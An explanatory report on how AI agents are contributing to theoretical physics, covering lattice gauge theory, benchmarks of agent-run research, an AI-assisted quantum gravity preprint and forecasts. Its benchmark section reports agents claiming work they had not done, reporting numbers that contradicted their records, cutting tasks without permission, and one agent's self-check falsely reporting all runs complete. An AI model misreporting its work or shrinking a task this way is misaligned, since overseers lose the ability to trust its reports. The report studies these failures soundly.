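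The corrections add up to something finite only because the contributions of different particles cancel. One family of matter particles contains 15 kinds if all of them are counted as left-handed. Their hypercharges, which are closely related to electric charge, satisfy

6(1/6)³ + 3(−2/3)³ + 3(1/3)³ + 2(−1/2)³ + 1³ = 0.

Without this cancellation and a few similar ones, the Standard Model would be inconsistent.

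Craig proposed extending Lüscher's result by refining the lattice. He revised the strategy several times with Astra and outside experts, and Astra led the work on the final proof. Craig wrote some sections of the paper and extensively rewrote the proof Astra had written. He and his colleagues also proposed tests, which Astra carried out. He calls both the model and the human experts, especially Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, essential to the result. Craig is a visiting scientist at OpenAI, which published his account of the work as a guest post, *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*.

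Lean accepted all sixteen parts of the formal version. AI agents, rather than a committee of physicists, compared the formal statements with the mathematics in the paper. The Yang–Mills committee had found a weakness at this step. Besides using Lean, Craig tried a similar construction in two dimensions, where he could calculate examples directly, and obtained an equivalent result in four dimensions by a different route.

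Other physicists soon took up the problem. Edward Witten's *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) credits Craig with overcoming the difficulties and builds a lattice definition from two facts, one of which Craig had also used. While Witten was writing, a physicist named Hsu published another construction based on the same two facts. The two constructions are good evidence that the main idea is sound, because an error in Craig's long proof would not necessarily affect them.

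Craig describes the lattice definition as a matter of principle, and nobody has yet turned it into a method for realistic simulations. He also leaves open whether the theory has a proper limit as the lattice spacing goes to zero. OpenAI's existence proof addresses that question for pure Yang–Mills theory.

### Assumptions that no proof can test

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. Lean would accept derivations of both Newton's and Einstein's figures for the bending of starlight, since each follows from its own theory.

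The Navier–Stokes result establishes that the speed of a fluid can become infinite in the equations, which treat the fluid as continuous. Real water is made of molecules, so the equations stop describing it before its speed becomes infinite. The black-hole results hold in anti-de Sitter space and in a universe with two dimensions of space, neither of which describes our universe.

Craig writes that in physics "there is a great deal more that can go wrong" than a faulty step from assumptions to conclusion. For example, the Standard Model, the theory he set out to define, leaves out gravity and has no particle that could account for dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. Physicists learned about dark matter by observing the sky, and they could not have found that the theory lacked it by proving things about the Standard Model.

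## Choosing questions and carrying research through

Anastasia Volovich proposed the nine-loop calculation, the Clay Institute posed the Yang–Mills problem, and Nathaniel Craig thought of refining the lattice. In each case, people had chosen a question worth answering, in a form that known methods might be able to answer, before an agent started work on it. Physicists call the judgement behind such choices taste, which includes knowing what to leave out of a problem and when to abandon it for another.

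### Laughlin's guess

Robert Laughlin's explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect began with a choice he could not have made by calculation. When a current flows through a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field, the field pushes the electrons to one side, which creates a voltage across the layer. The ratio of this voltage to the current is the Hall resistance. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing found that it rises with the field in steps, although one would expect it to rise steadily. The electrons can have only certain energies, each energy level has room for a fixed number of them, and a step appears when they fill a whole number of levels.

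In 1982 Daniel Tsui, Horst Störmer and Arthur Gossard found a step where the electrons filled only a third of the lowest level. The theory of separate electrons predicted no step at one-third, so the explanation had to involve the repulsion between electrons.

Laughlin described the position of each electron by a complex number z = x + iy. In the lowest level, the wavefunction, which determines how likely each arrangement of the electrons is, must be a polynomial in these numbers multiplied by a fixed bell-shaped factor. This leaves a lot of freedom. For ten electrons at one-third filling, the polynomial has about 250,000 independent coefficients, and a real sample contains billions of electrons. Laughlin guessed that the polynomial was a product with one factor f(zᵢ − zⱼ) for each pair of electrons, and the same function f every time. Three requirements then settled the rest:

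1. Exchanging two electrons must reverse the sign of the wavefunction, so f must be odd.
2. The state must keep its form when the layer rotates, so f can contain only one power of z. Therefore f(z) = z^m, where m is an odd whole number.
3. With N electrons, the highest power of any one z is m(N − 1), which gives the electrons m(N − 1) + 1 places in the level. For large N they fill 1/m of the places, so one-third filling requires m = 3.

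The result, with lengths in units set by the magnetic field, is

ψ = ∏_(i<j) (zᵢ − zⱼ)³ × exp(−Σ|zᵢ|²/4).

The chance of finding two electrons a small distance r apart is proportional to r⁶, compared with r² in a full level. The electrons therefore stay well apart, and their repulsion adds little energy.

The equations did not require a product over pairs, and the exact solution for real electrons is slightly different. Laughlin also left out the material's impurities and the layer's thickness. When he compared his formula with exact solutions for a few electrons, it came very close. A problem in the style of TheoPhysEval could state this wavefunction and ask for its energy, but only after someone had thought of the wavefunction.

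Sous gives a second example, in which Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher replaced a problem they could not solve. They were studying phase transitions, such as the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet. Near the critical temperature T_c, the distance over which atoms influence one another grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν), and ν is very hard to calculate in three dimensions. In four dimensions it is simply 1/2. Wilson and Fisher therefore worked in 4 − ε dimensions, as if ε were small, and set ε = 1 at the end. For the simplest magnets the method gives

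ν = 1/2 + ε/12 + 7ε²/162 + …

The first term alone gives 0.5, the first two give 0.583 and the first three give 0.627, close to the true value of about 0.630. Nobody can make a magnet with 3.9 dimensions, but studying one on paper made this estimate possible.

### What physicists have noticed about agents

Chandra and colleagues found agents poor at this kind of work. Physicists broadly share a sense of what makes a problem interesting, though they are far from a consensus. Agents do not seem to share that taste. When asked to suggest new problems, they "focus excessively on details that a human might find uninteresting". They are also not good at switching to a simpler problem when the first proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a physicist cannot yet hand an agent a major problem and expect it to find the solution alone.

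They base these remarks on their own experience and on conversations, and say they cannot quantify them. They add that other researchers might have had different experiences and that they are not making claims about future AI. Matthew Schwartz saw the same lack of taste when Claude looked for uses for BootLoops.

According to Sous, agents drift during a project, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established. They "often struggle to identify the next meaningful step despite knowing the mechanics". The nine-loop calculation went better, but its goal fitted into one sentence and physicists had already published the method.

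Some developers have built systems to carry research from the first idea to the finished paper. Schwartz mentions Kosmos from FutureHouse, Carl from the Autoscience Institute and Denario from the Simons Foundation. He finds their successes "a bit forced", because they run hundreds or thousands of trials and define the best one as interesting. No program can pick out an interesting question the way Lean can pick a correct proof out of many attempts. First impressions are not reliable either. Welleck and colleagues cite a study by Si and others in which ideas from language models looked novel but lost most of that novelty once somebody carried them out.

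All this is hard to measure because open research has no reference answers. Suvrat Raju told Kagan-Kans that one can keep asking agents about it, "But that's not an evaluation." Two benchmarks published in October partly avoided this problem by setting the research direction in advance, so they test what an agent does with a question but not whether it can find one.

### Nine agents and 135 papers

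For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck and colleagues recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. For each of 15 papers, one of its authors proposed a follow-up study that nobody had published and that would deserve publication if done well. The studies covered quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning, and could all be done on a computer.

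About half of the directions were exploratory. One starts from a paper in which a superconducting quantum chip simulated waves in a plasma. The agent has to add an interaction to the model and find out whether the model then reproduces the plasma's more complicated behaviour. In another, the agent has to find where an established theory of laser beams crossing in a plasma stops matching simulations, and which of the theory's assumptions fails first. The agent has to decide which experiments would answer these questions.

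Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the direction, and the full list of conditions its own paper had to meet. It had internet access, a powerful computer and no time limit. Whenever it stopped, software restarted it with a prompt to review its work, up to five times.

The conditions covered three things:

- **Integrity:** the agent did what its paper claims, and the numbers match its records.
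- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records are all there.
- **Sufficiency:** the work reaches the standard that the scientist set.

A paper had to meet every condition, and none of the 135 did. On integrity alone, 114 failed.

| Agent's model | Integrity conditions met (%) | Other conditions met (%) | Papers that passed on integrity, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 83.6 | 11 |
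| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.7 | 74.9 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 | 51.8 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 0 |

In 90 of the papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the agent's records, and in 68, the agent claimed work it had not done. Astra did much better than the rest. In one paper it claimed work it had not done, but its numbers never contradicted its records.

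### How much the zero means

The zero partly reflects how strict the test was. The most common fault, found in 128 papers, was a missing or inadequate file, such as a dated plan written before the experiments or a log of each training run. Astra met 84 per cent of the conditions on completeness and sufficiency. If a list had 20 such conditions and they were independent, Astra would meet all of them about 3 per cent of the time (0.836²⁰), so the most likely result for 15 papers would be no passes. Human scientists might fail such a list too, but there is no human score for comparison because nobody had pursued these directions before.

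When Welleck and colleagues required only 90 per cent of the conditions, four of Astra's 15 papers reached the scientists' standard, as did three each from Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Astra missed required scientific targets in nine of its 15 papers, in addition to leaving out paperwork.

Astra itself graded the papers, in a separate role. It judged each paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if Astra judged it met at least three of those times. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later paper that reuses the 135 submissions, explains that each verdict came with a written justification and pointers to the evidence.

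To test the grader, Welleck and colleagues showed the scientists anonymous papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The scientists made 41 criticisms about failures to follow the direction they had set, and the grader's verdicts matched all 41. It did worse on criticisms of scientific quality and impact. The conditions covered about three-quarters of these, and the grader's verdicts matched 64 per cent of the ones covered. The comparison started from criticisms, so it could not show whether the grader also rejected work that a scientist would have accepted. It also included none of Astra's papers, so a bias in Astra's own favour remains possible, although even that would not have produced a single pass.

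### How agents went astray

Welleck and colleagues also reviewed the records of 64 submissions by hand. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but wrote down the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

Fable 5 made a mistake of the first kind in a study of kernels, which are mathematical functions used in a quantum algorithm. It planned to test four families of kernels at two settings, but the program it wrote to start the experiments included only one of the settings. Fable 5 then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, but based the check on the first program's list. The check reported all 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. In later reviews, Fable 5 relied on this check and never went back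 to its original plan.

GPT-5.6-Sol developed a new method that beat the older one on one split of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also missed the target for learning from little data and did worse on all three new materials. It then wrote the paper around these results. Reporting them was honest, but a good researcher would probably have tried another approach before writing the paper.

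The 64 records came from a pool of 105, the number that seven agents would produce rather than nine. Astra and Opus 5.5 may therefore be poorly represented in the sample, although Welleck and colleagues say it covers all nine agents. The counts are better evidence about the models from early summer than about those two.

### When the assumptions of a paper change

A second benchmark, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is closer to theoretical physics. It has 63 Reproduce problems, in which a model has to derive a published result, and 43 Discover problems, in which it has to work out what follows from a change to a published theory. Most problems have four or five parts, and a model solves a problem only if it gets every part right, including the derivation.

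| Model | Reproduce (%) | Discover, without tools (%) | Discover, with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.3 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.1 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.0 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52.4 | 18.6 | 39.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49.2 | 23.3 | 37.2 |

Models attempted Reproduce without tools, so its scores are best compared with the middle column. Four models did worse on Discover. Qwen, for instance, solved 33 of 63 problems on Reproduce but 8 of 43 on Discover. These four models may have relied on published results they had seen, or used familiar arguments that no longer applied. GPT-5.6-Sol did slightly better on Discover, but the difference could be due to chance. Changing a theory's assumptions therefore does not hinder every language model.

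The comparison is rough because the two tracks contain different problems and a different mix of fields. Zhang and colleagues also collected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers through a chat interface but used a different procedure for the other models.

The mistakes themselves are more informative. On Discover problems that a model answered both with and without tools, the tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67. Conceptual errors rose slightly, from 70 to 75. One conceptual error involved three polynomials, each pair of which had a root in common. DeepSeek concluded that all three shared a root. This is wrong, as an example shows:

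Q = (1 − t)(1 − 2t)(1 − 3t), R = (1 − t)(1 − 4t), S = (1 − 2t)(1 − 4t).

Q and R share the root t = 1, Q and S share t = 1/2, and R and S share t = 1/4, but no root belongs to all three. Even if a computer multiplies these polynomials correctly, the result may not show that a model has drawn the wrong conclusion.

Discover specifies what the model should change and derive, so someone else has already decided that the change is worth studying.

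### A lasting limit, or only last summer's models?

Results from successive models suggest that much of AI's trouble with long projects is temporary. Six of GPT-5.6-Sol's papers passed on integrity, compared with 11 of those by Astra, which came out two months later. Anthropic's Opus 5 met 60 per cent of the integrity conditions, and its successor Opus 5.5 met 90 per cent. Neither benchmark includes Fable 5.2, which settled two questions about black holes in November, and PHYRD does not include Astra.

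Lu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, found that models lacked physical intuition and often ignored constraints. They argued that better prompts alone would not fix this, and called for agents trained on the way physicists reason. Little more than a year later, Astra solved 49 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems with a single prompt for each. Astra is a new model, so this result does not contradict their claim about prompts, but the limits they described did not last long for calculations. Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, reports that in March Schwartz showed young physicists a slide saying that AI would keep getting better at physics and human physicists would not.

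A better harness could prevent some failures without a new model. It could compare the finished runs with the original plan, which would have caught Fable 5's missing experiments. It could also keep a file of decisions for an agent that forgets them. Chandra and colleagues used ordinary consumer harnesses, and note that specialised ones have had success in mathematics.

More time is less likely to help. In an analysis that seems to cover mainly the older models, Welleck and colleagues found that an agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote much better papers than DeepSeek, though it typically worked for 2.9 hours and DeepSeek for 19.5. An agent can use the extra hours to refine its method without detecting that the method needs replacing.

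Stronger models also make fewer conceptual errors, which would otherwise be the best candidate for a lasting limit because tools do not remove them. With tools, GPT-5.6-Sol made four in the 225 parts of the Discover problems, while Qwen made 24. There are no comparable scores to show whether stronger models are also better at choosing questions.

### Whether a model can learn taste

A developer could try to teach a model taste by collecting physicists' opinions. The physicists would compare pairs of research questions and say which one they would rather see answered. The model would learn to give each question a score s, such that the chance of a physicist preferring A to B is

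P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A's score is higher by 1, the formula predicts that about 73 per cent of physicists will prefer A. Developers have long used this method to train chatbots to give answers people like. They could then train a model to propose questions that score well.

Zhang and colleagues report some success with a related skill. A separate study trained models on 17,577 exercises made from physics papers. In most of them, the model had to decide whether a claim followed from certain equations, was only consistent with them or contradicted them. A small model that learned from a larger one in this way improved from 61 to 72 per cent on a set of olympiad-style science problems, though some of the gain came from an initial round of ordinary training. A physicist's judgement includes knowing whether a conclusion follows, but that question has a right answer, unlike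 most questions about whether a conclusion is interesting.

Physicists mostly acquire taste by working with other physicists, and much of it never gets written down. Qi (2026) argues in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* that language models are changing how people carry, copy and share this know-how. If he is right, a model that learned taste from a few good supervisors could pass it on to every user. Physicists who routinely correct agents may already be producing useful material, since each correction records what an expert thought mattered.

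The difficulty is deciding whose taste to copy. If 70 out of 100 physicists prefer question A, a scoring system that perfectly matches the majority will favor A, but the other 30 are sometimes right. When Yang presented his and Mills's theory at Princeton in 1954, Wolfgang Pauli objected that it seemed to require massless particles that nobody had seen. Physicists took about two decades to build successful theories of the weak and strong forces on it. A model trained in 1960 on expert opinion or citations would probably have given work on the theory a low score.

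Matt von Hippel made a similar point in February 2026 in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, a post on his blog, 4gravitons. He was responding to Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic and had studied with the famous theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed. Von Hippel wrote that a student of Arkani-Hamed's might well think universities simply hire the best people to do the obviously best research, but that "the best research is not obvious." He expected the people running AI to apply it mostly to topics they had heard were important, much as philanthropists fund the fields they have heard of. The nine-loop problem fits this pattern, since by von Hippel's account some of Anthropic's staff picked it after reading his blog.

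## Forming theories that change the understanding of nature

People who ask whether AI can make a discovery in physics may mean a new result within a known theory, a new theory built from known ideas, or a new concept that changes what physicists think the world contains.

The discovery of Neptune was a new result within a known theory. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to work out that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Observers in Berlin found the planet within one degree of the position he predicted. Le Verrier later tried the same approach on Mercury, whose orbit also didn't fit Newton's theory, and predicted a planet close to the Sun. That planet does not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required a different theory of gravity.

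Steven Weinberg built a new theory from known ideas in 1967. Sheldon Glashow had already proposed a Yang–Mills theory that united electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force. Its symmetry seemed to require that the particles carrying the weak force have no mass, but they had to be heavy. Peter Higgs and others had shown in 1964 how a field that fills all of space can give such particles mass. Weinberg combined the two ideas, as Abdus Salam did independently, and in 1983 experimenters at CERN found the heavy particles the theory predicted.

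Special relativity brought in a new concept, even though its most important equations already existed. In 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published a formula for the time t′ of an observer moving at speed v:

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Lorentz thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and he regarded t′ as a mathematical aid. Einstein argued in 1905 that t′ is the time a moving clock shows. If two lamps 300 metres apart flash at the same moment for someone on the ground, they flash 0.75 microseconds apart for someone passing at 60 per cent of the speed of light, and neither observer is wrong. Einstein's theory needed neither the ether nor a single time that everybody shares. It gave the same numbers as Lorentz's, so nobody could have told the two theories apart by checking the calculations.

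The nine-loop amplitude, the Yang–Mills proof and Claude's two black-hole results are all new, but they fall within known theories. Nathaniel Craig's lattice construction defines an existing theory. Of the AI-assisted work, a late-November preprint on quantum gravity comes closest to a new theory.

### A theory of gravity made with 400 million tokens

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions, for a universe without matter. Chandrasekaran posted the paper on 25 November and had revised it twice by 4 December. He works both at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026).

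Physicists usually calculate quantum effects as a series in powers of the strength of the force. With gravity, the contributions of very short wavelengths make terms in the series infinite, and nobody can remove all the infinities. Chandrasekaran argues that at least some of them appear only because physicists expand in this way too early. A made-up integral shows how that can happen:

∫₁^∞ dk / [k(1 + Gk)] = ln(1 + 1/G).

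The integral is finite for any positive G, and is about 4.6 for G = 0.01. But expanding the integrand in powers of G first gives 1/k − G + G²k − …, and the integral of every term is infinite. In Chandrasekaran's theory, gravity acts like the factor 1 + Gk. Gravitational waves bend nearby rays of light towards one another, and this focusing keeps the total finite as he includes ever shorter wavelengths.

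Chandrasekaran builds the theory on light cones, the surfaces that flashes of light trace out in spacetime, instead of describing all of space at one moment. Two light cones can enclose a region called a causal diamond. Einstein's equations constrain the gravitational field on the cones, and he solves these constraints first. He then turns the remaining variables into quantum ones and joins diamonds together to describe larger regions. He also argues that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent states.

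That argument matters for the entropy of black holes. *The School on Gravity*, a set of lectures from October, explains that the most direct way of quantising matter and gravity gives an infinite entropy, because of short wavelengths at the horizon. *The School on Gravity* (2026) contrasts this with another method, the path integral, which gives the finite value that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s. In units where the speed of light is 1, their value for a black hole of mass M is s = 4πGM²/ħ, where ħ is the constant that sets the size of quantum effects. Chandrasekaran obtains this value and the next correction to it:

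S = s + (106/45) ln s + …

Ashoke Sen had published the coefficient 106/45 in 2012. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, s is about 10⁷⁷ and the correction is about 418, so no one is likely to measure it. Theorists use the coefficient to compare theories. In loop quantum gravity, a rival approach, the corresponding number for a non-rotating black hole of fixed area is −3/2.

The agreement with Sen is weaker evidence than it seems. Chandrasekaran points out that both calculations use the same term for the effect of curvature on gravitational waves. That term contributes (212/45) ln r, where r is the radius of the black hole. Since s is proportional to r², this equals (106/45) ln s, apart from a constant. The other steps in his calculation change the coefficient by −1/2, +1, −1 and +1/2, which add up to zero. (The regrouping is this reference's own.) The number therefore comes from a known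 result, and the match confirms only that the new parts of his theory do not change it.

Chandrasekaran also derives Einstein's equations, with their first quantum correction, for low energies. He has not calculated how two gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity, scatter off each other. He calls that an important test and leaves it for later.

### Who supplied the ideas

Chandrasekaran is the only author. In his acknowledgements he writes that he developed "several of the calculations and proofs" with Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens that OpenAI paid for. This is roughly ten times what Astra used with web search on all 50 problems of TheoPhysEval. He does not say which calculations and proofs, and there is no public record of the conversations.

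The best available account of the ideas is third-hand. *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), on the physics blog atdotde, includes Claude's summary of an article about the preprint in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*. According to that summary, Chandrasekaran says he chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged the answers. This is plausible, because the preprint continues a line of research on light cones that he had already contributed to. It would also match the division of labour in Craig's work with Astra.

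### How physicists received it

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, shared the preprint online, and some people on social media called it a theory of everything. Specialists were much less impressed. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London replied within a day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but writes that the preprint "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity."

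One of his objections applies to any attempt to turn a classical theory into a quantum one. In classical physics, position x and momentum p are ordinary numbers, so the order of multiplication makes no difference. In quantum theory, xp − px = iħ. A classical expression such as x²p² can therefore become either xp²x or ½(x²p² + p²x²), which differ by ħ². The classical theory does not determine which to use, and different choices can lead to different predictions.

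Oppenheim also doubts that solving the restrictions before quantising gives the same theory as quantising first, and he notes that Chandrasekaran did not check this. In the version of 4 December, Chandrasekaran lists both matters as open questions and shows that the two procedures agree in one simple case but not in general.

A third objection concerns the entropy calculation. A theory of quantum gravity ought to explain the entropy by counting a black hole's states. According to Oppenheim, Chandrasekaran uses an older, indirect argument instead, and his proof that the number of states is finite assumes that conclusion.

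Oppenheim asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the preprint against each. They listed 21. By their count, Chandrasekaran solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of their work, and he has a competing theory, which he calls "postquantum". But the objections about ordering and the restrictions do not depend on the agents or on his theory, and Chandrasekaran's own list of open questions supports them.

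*Business Insider* collected other reactions, which the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* relayed on 30 November. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, saw no substantial progress. Hontas Farmer of Chicago State University found overlaps with earlier work and no new testable prediction. The theorist Nirmalya Kajuri thought the preprint made some progress without solving the problem. He added that a similar paper would not have received so much attention before AI. A blogger at atdotde, who had only skimmed the preprint before discussing it with Claude, also concluded that important issues remained.

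For now, the preprint presents a candidate for a new theory built from known ideas. Even if the theory succeeds, it will not show that Astra can form such a theory, because a physicist seems to have chosen the ideas.

### Could a model trained on old books find relativity?

A developer could test this without waiting for a new theory by training a model only on text from before a famous discovery and seeing whether the model makes the discovery itself. In the best-known proposal of this kind, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis would stop the training text at 1911 and see whether the model arrived at general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

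The choice of year greatly affects how much a model would have to discover. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and his observation about free fall, Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. A model with text up to 1911 would still have to realise that gravity is the curvature of space and time, but it would have most of the ideas it needed. With text up to 1904, it would have to find special relativity first. It could copy Lorentz's formula from the text, so the examiners would have to check whether it also gave up the ether.

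Several groups have trained models on old text. Researchers in Zurich made Ranke-4B, a family of models mainly for historians, whose earliest cut-off date is 1913. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, trained on about 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They mentioned Hassabis's question as a reason to build such models, but did not report that Talkie had discovered any physics.

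Michael Hla made the most direct attempt, also in 2026. He trained a small model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Some of its answers contained the right idea, for example that light consists of definite quantities of energy. The model did not turn these ideas into a theory, and Hla considered it too small for serious reasoning.

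A failure of this kind is hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1900 than developers use to train a leading model today, so a model trained only on that text will be weak at everything, including ordinary physics problems. It might fail to find relativity for the same reason it fails to solve a textbook exercise.

A success could also mislead if later knowledge had leaked into the training text. Libraries sometimes give a scanned book the wrong date, and a reprint of an old book may have a modern introduction. If 10,000 documents in a collection of 10 million contain later material, a filter that catches 99 per cent of them still misses 100, and one physics textbook among those could invalidate the test. Talkie's developers found that an earlier version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Developers can't avoid the problem by telling Astra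 or Claude to pretend that it is 1904, because those models were trained on text about relativity.

The prompt can give away even more. Imagine that physicists in 1900 knew 1,000 puzzling facts and that three of them, taken together, pointed to quantum theory. There are

(1000 × 999 × 998)/6 ≈ 166 million

ways to choose three facts. A prompt that describes the right three has already done this search, which may have been the hardest part of the discovery. Hla's prompts gave this kind of help, since he chose the experiments knowing what they had led to. An examiner who reads through thousands of answers with Einstein's theory in mind can give similar help by picking out the sentence that sounds most like it.

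A better test would require the model to derive a number that it could not have read. The bending of starlight would be suitable, because text from 1911 contains only Einstein's early, mistaken figure. If a model rejected that figure, explained why and derived 1.75 arcseconds without a hint, the result would be hard to attribute to luck. Nobody has reported such a result. Mercury's orbit would not be a suitable test, because a model could adjust a theory to fit the known figure.

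### Hopes and objections

Jim Halverson, a theorist at Northeastern University in Boston, hopes that AI will help physicists build "intellectual skyscrapers" that symbolize a new era, as real skyscrapers did the industrial one. In his vision, physicists still develop the theories, and AI helps them go further. He has a professional interest in the idea because, according to *The New York Times*, he advises an AI start-up called Physical Superintelligence.

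The strongest reason to share his hope is how widely language models have read. Weinberg needed to know about two developments that few people had thought of connecting. A language model has read about nearly every development in physics, far more than any one physicist can follow. AI has already moved methods between fields, as when Claude applied a technique from sphere packing to black holes. But wide reading alone produces far too many combinations, and agents have so far lacked the kind of judgement needed to recognise the few worth pursuing.

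Rapid progress is another reason for hope, though most of the measured progress has been in calculation. No benchmark measures how well AI forms theories, so the scores are little evidence of how fast it is improving at that.

Weinberg's theory largely rearranged known ideas, so a model might form new theories even if sceptics are right that training on existing work only lets it rearrange that work. Their objection is a stronger reason to doubt that a model could form new concepts. Einstein learned from existing work too, but a model that learns to predict text learns what physicists usually wrote, and in 1904 most of them described light as a wave in the ether. Developers can train a model to depart from its sources by rewarding it for better answers, but to reward a better concept they would need a way to recognise it before physicists had accepted it.

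The lack of an AI-led breakthrough so far is harder to weigh. Astra was less than three months old when Chandrasekaran posted his preprint, and Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years. But Claude took only 10 hours to do thesis calculations that had taken Emre Onur Kahya a year. If AI sped up the forming of theories by the same factor, eight years of work would take a little over three days, and a few months without a new theory would be some evidence that AI can't yet form one. Nobody knows whether the speedup from one set of calculations applies to forming theories.

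Vague targets are probably the more serious obstacle. An agent that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis knows what it has to prove, but physicists do not agree on what would count as a solution to quantum gravity. Kagan-Kans makes a similar point about the field's biggest questions. Oppenheim suggests three quick checks for any candidate theory:

- Does it give the right black-hole entropy by counting states?
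- Does it have the symmetry of general relativity, whose equations keep the same form in any coordinates?
- Does it reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are small?

He thinks Chandrasekaran's theory has not passed any of the three checks. The checks could help physicists deal with many weak AI-written theories, but developers could not simply train a model on them. All three describe results that physicists already expect, and a model could learn to choose assumptions just to reproduce those results.

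### Theories that nobody understands

In *AI's black box problem*, published in the magazine *Physics World* in July, Malone (2026) raised the possibility that an AI could find a correct theory that no physicist could follow. Some experts quoted by *The New York Times* fear that people will soon not even know what computers are proving, much as Isaac Newton would be lost in modern mathematics.

Newton would have been lost at first in modern mathematics, but he could have learned it from a good teacher, as students do every year. Similarly, a theory that is merely long or unfamiliar may only need a better explanation, which physicists could ask an AI to write. The physicist David Deutsch accepted a similar standard in a 2025 conversation with Altman. When Altman asked, he agreed that a future model would convince him it was truly intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could tell the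 story of how and why it had done so.

A worse problem would be an AI that had no theory to explain. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Its predictions come from millions of numbers adjusted during training, and no one can read a theory of protein folding out of them. A similar system for physics might predict the result of every experiment without giving physicists a theory.

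An AI's correct prediction can be a discovery even if nobody understands how the system made it, because an experimenter can check it. For a new concept to be a discovery, physicists would have to learn what the world contains according to the theory, and they could not learn that from a list of successful predictions. Lorentz's formula, for example, gave correct predictions, but it took Einstein to explain what it meant for time.

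Understanding can also come later. In 1900 Max Planck introduced packets of energy to make a formula for heat radiation work, but he did not at first think light really consisted of them. Physicists took another quarter of a century to build quantum mechanics. By that precedent, an opaque but accurate AI system could start a discovery that people later complete.

### Forecasts

Most forecasts that give a date come from people who run AI companies, and the forecasts concern different kinds of discovery. In April 2025 Hassabis expected that within five to ten years AI might be able to both propose an important scientific conjecture and solve one. In November 2025 OpenAI predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The forecast for 2026 was too cautious, at least for mathematics.

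Early in 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told *Quanta Magazine* that there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two to three years. He thought that by then it would write papers as good as Edward Witten's with little human help. Physicists can check this prediction in 2028 or 2029, but they will have to agree on what makes a paper as good as one of Witten's.

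Oppenheim, who works at a university, also expects AI to succeed. On 26 November 2026, while arguing against an AI-assisted theory, he wrote that it is probably only a matter of time before AI succeeds in quantum gravity. He gave no year but said it might happen sooner than people imagine.

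## Testing theories against nature

If Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity turns out to be free of contradictions, physicists will still not know whether it is true. Marcela Carena, a theorist and the executive director of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, told *The New York Times* that theories in general have to be tested against nature, because a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe the real world. Carena used to head the theory division at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory near Chicago, according to the Perimeter Institute.

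### SU(5) and the lifetime of the proton

A 1974 theory by Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow illustrates her argument. It held that the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are parts of a single force. The Standard Model describes these forces with separate symmetries. One mixes the three "colours" of a quark, and another mixes pairs of particles, such as the electron and the neutrino. Georgi and Glashow combined these symmetries into a larger one, SU(5), which mixes sets of five.

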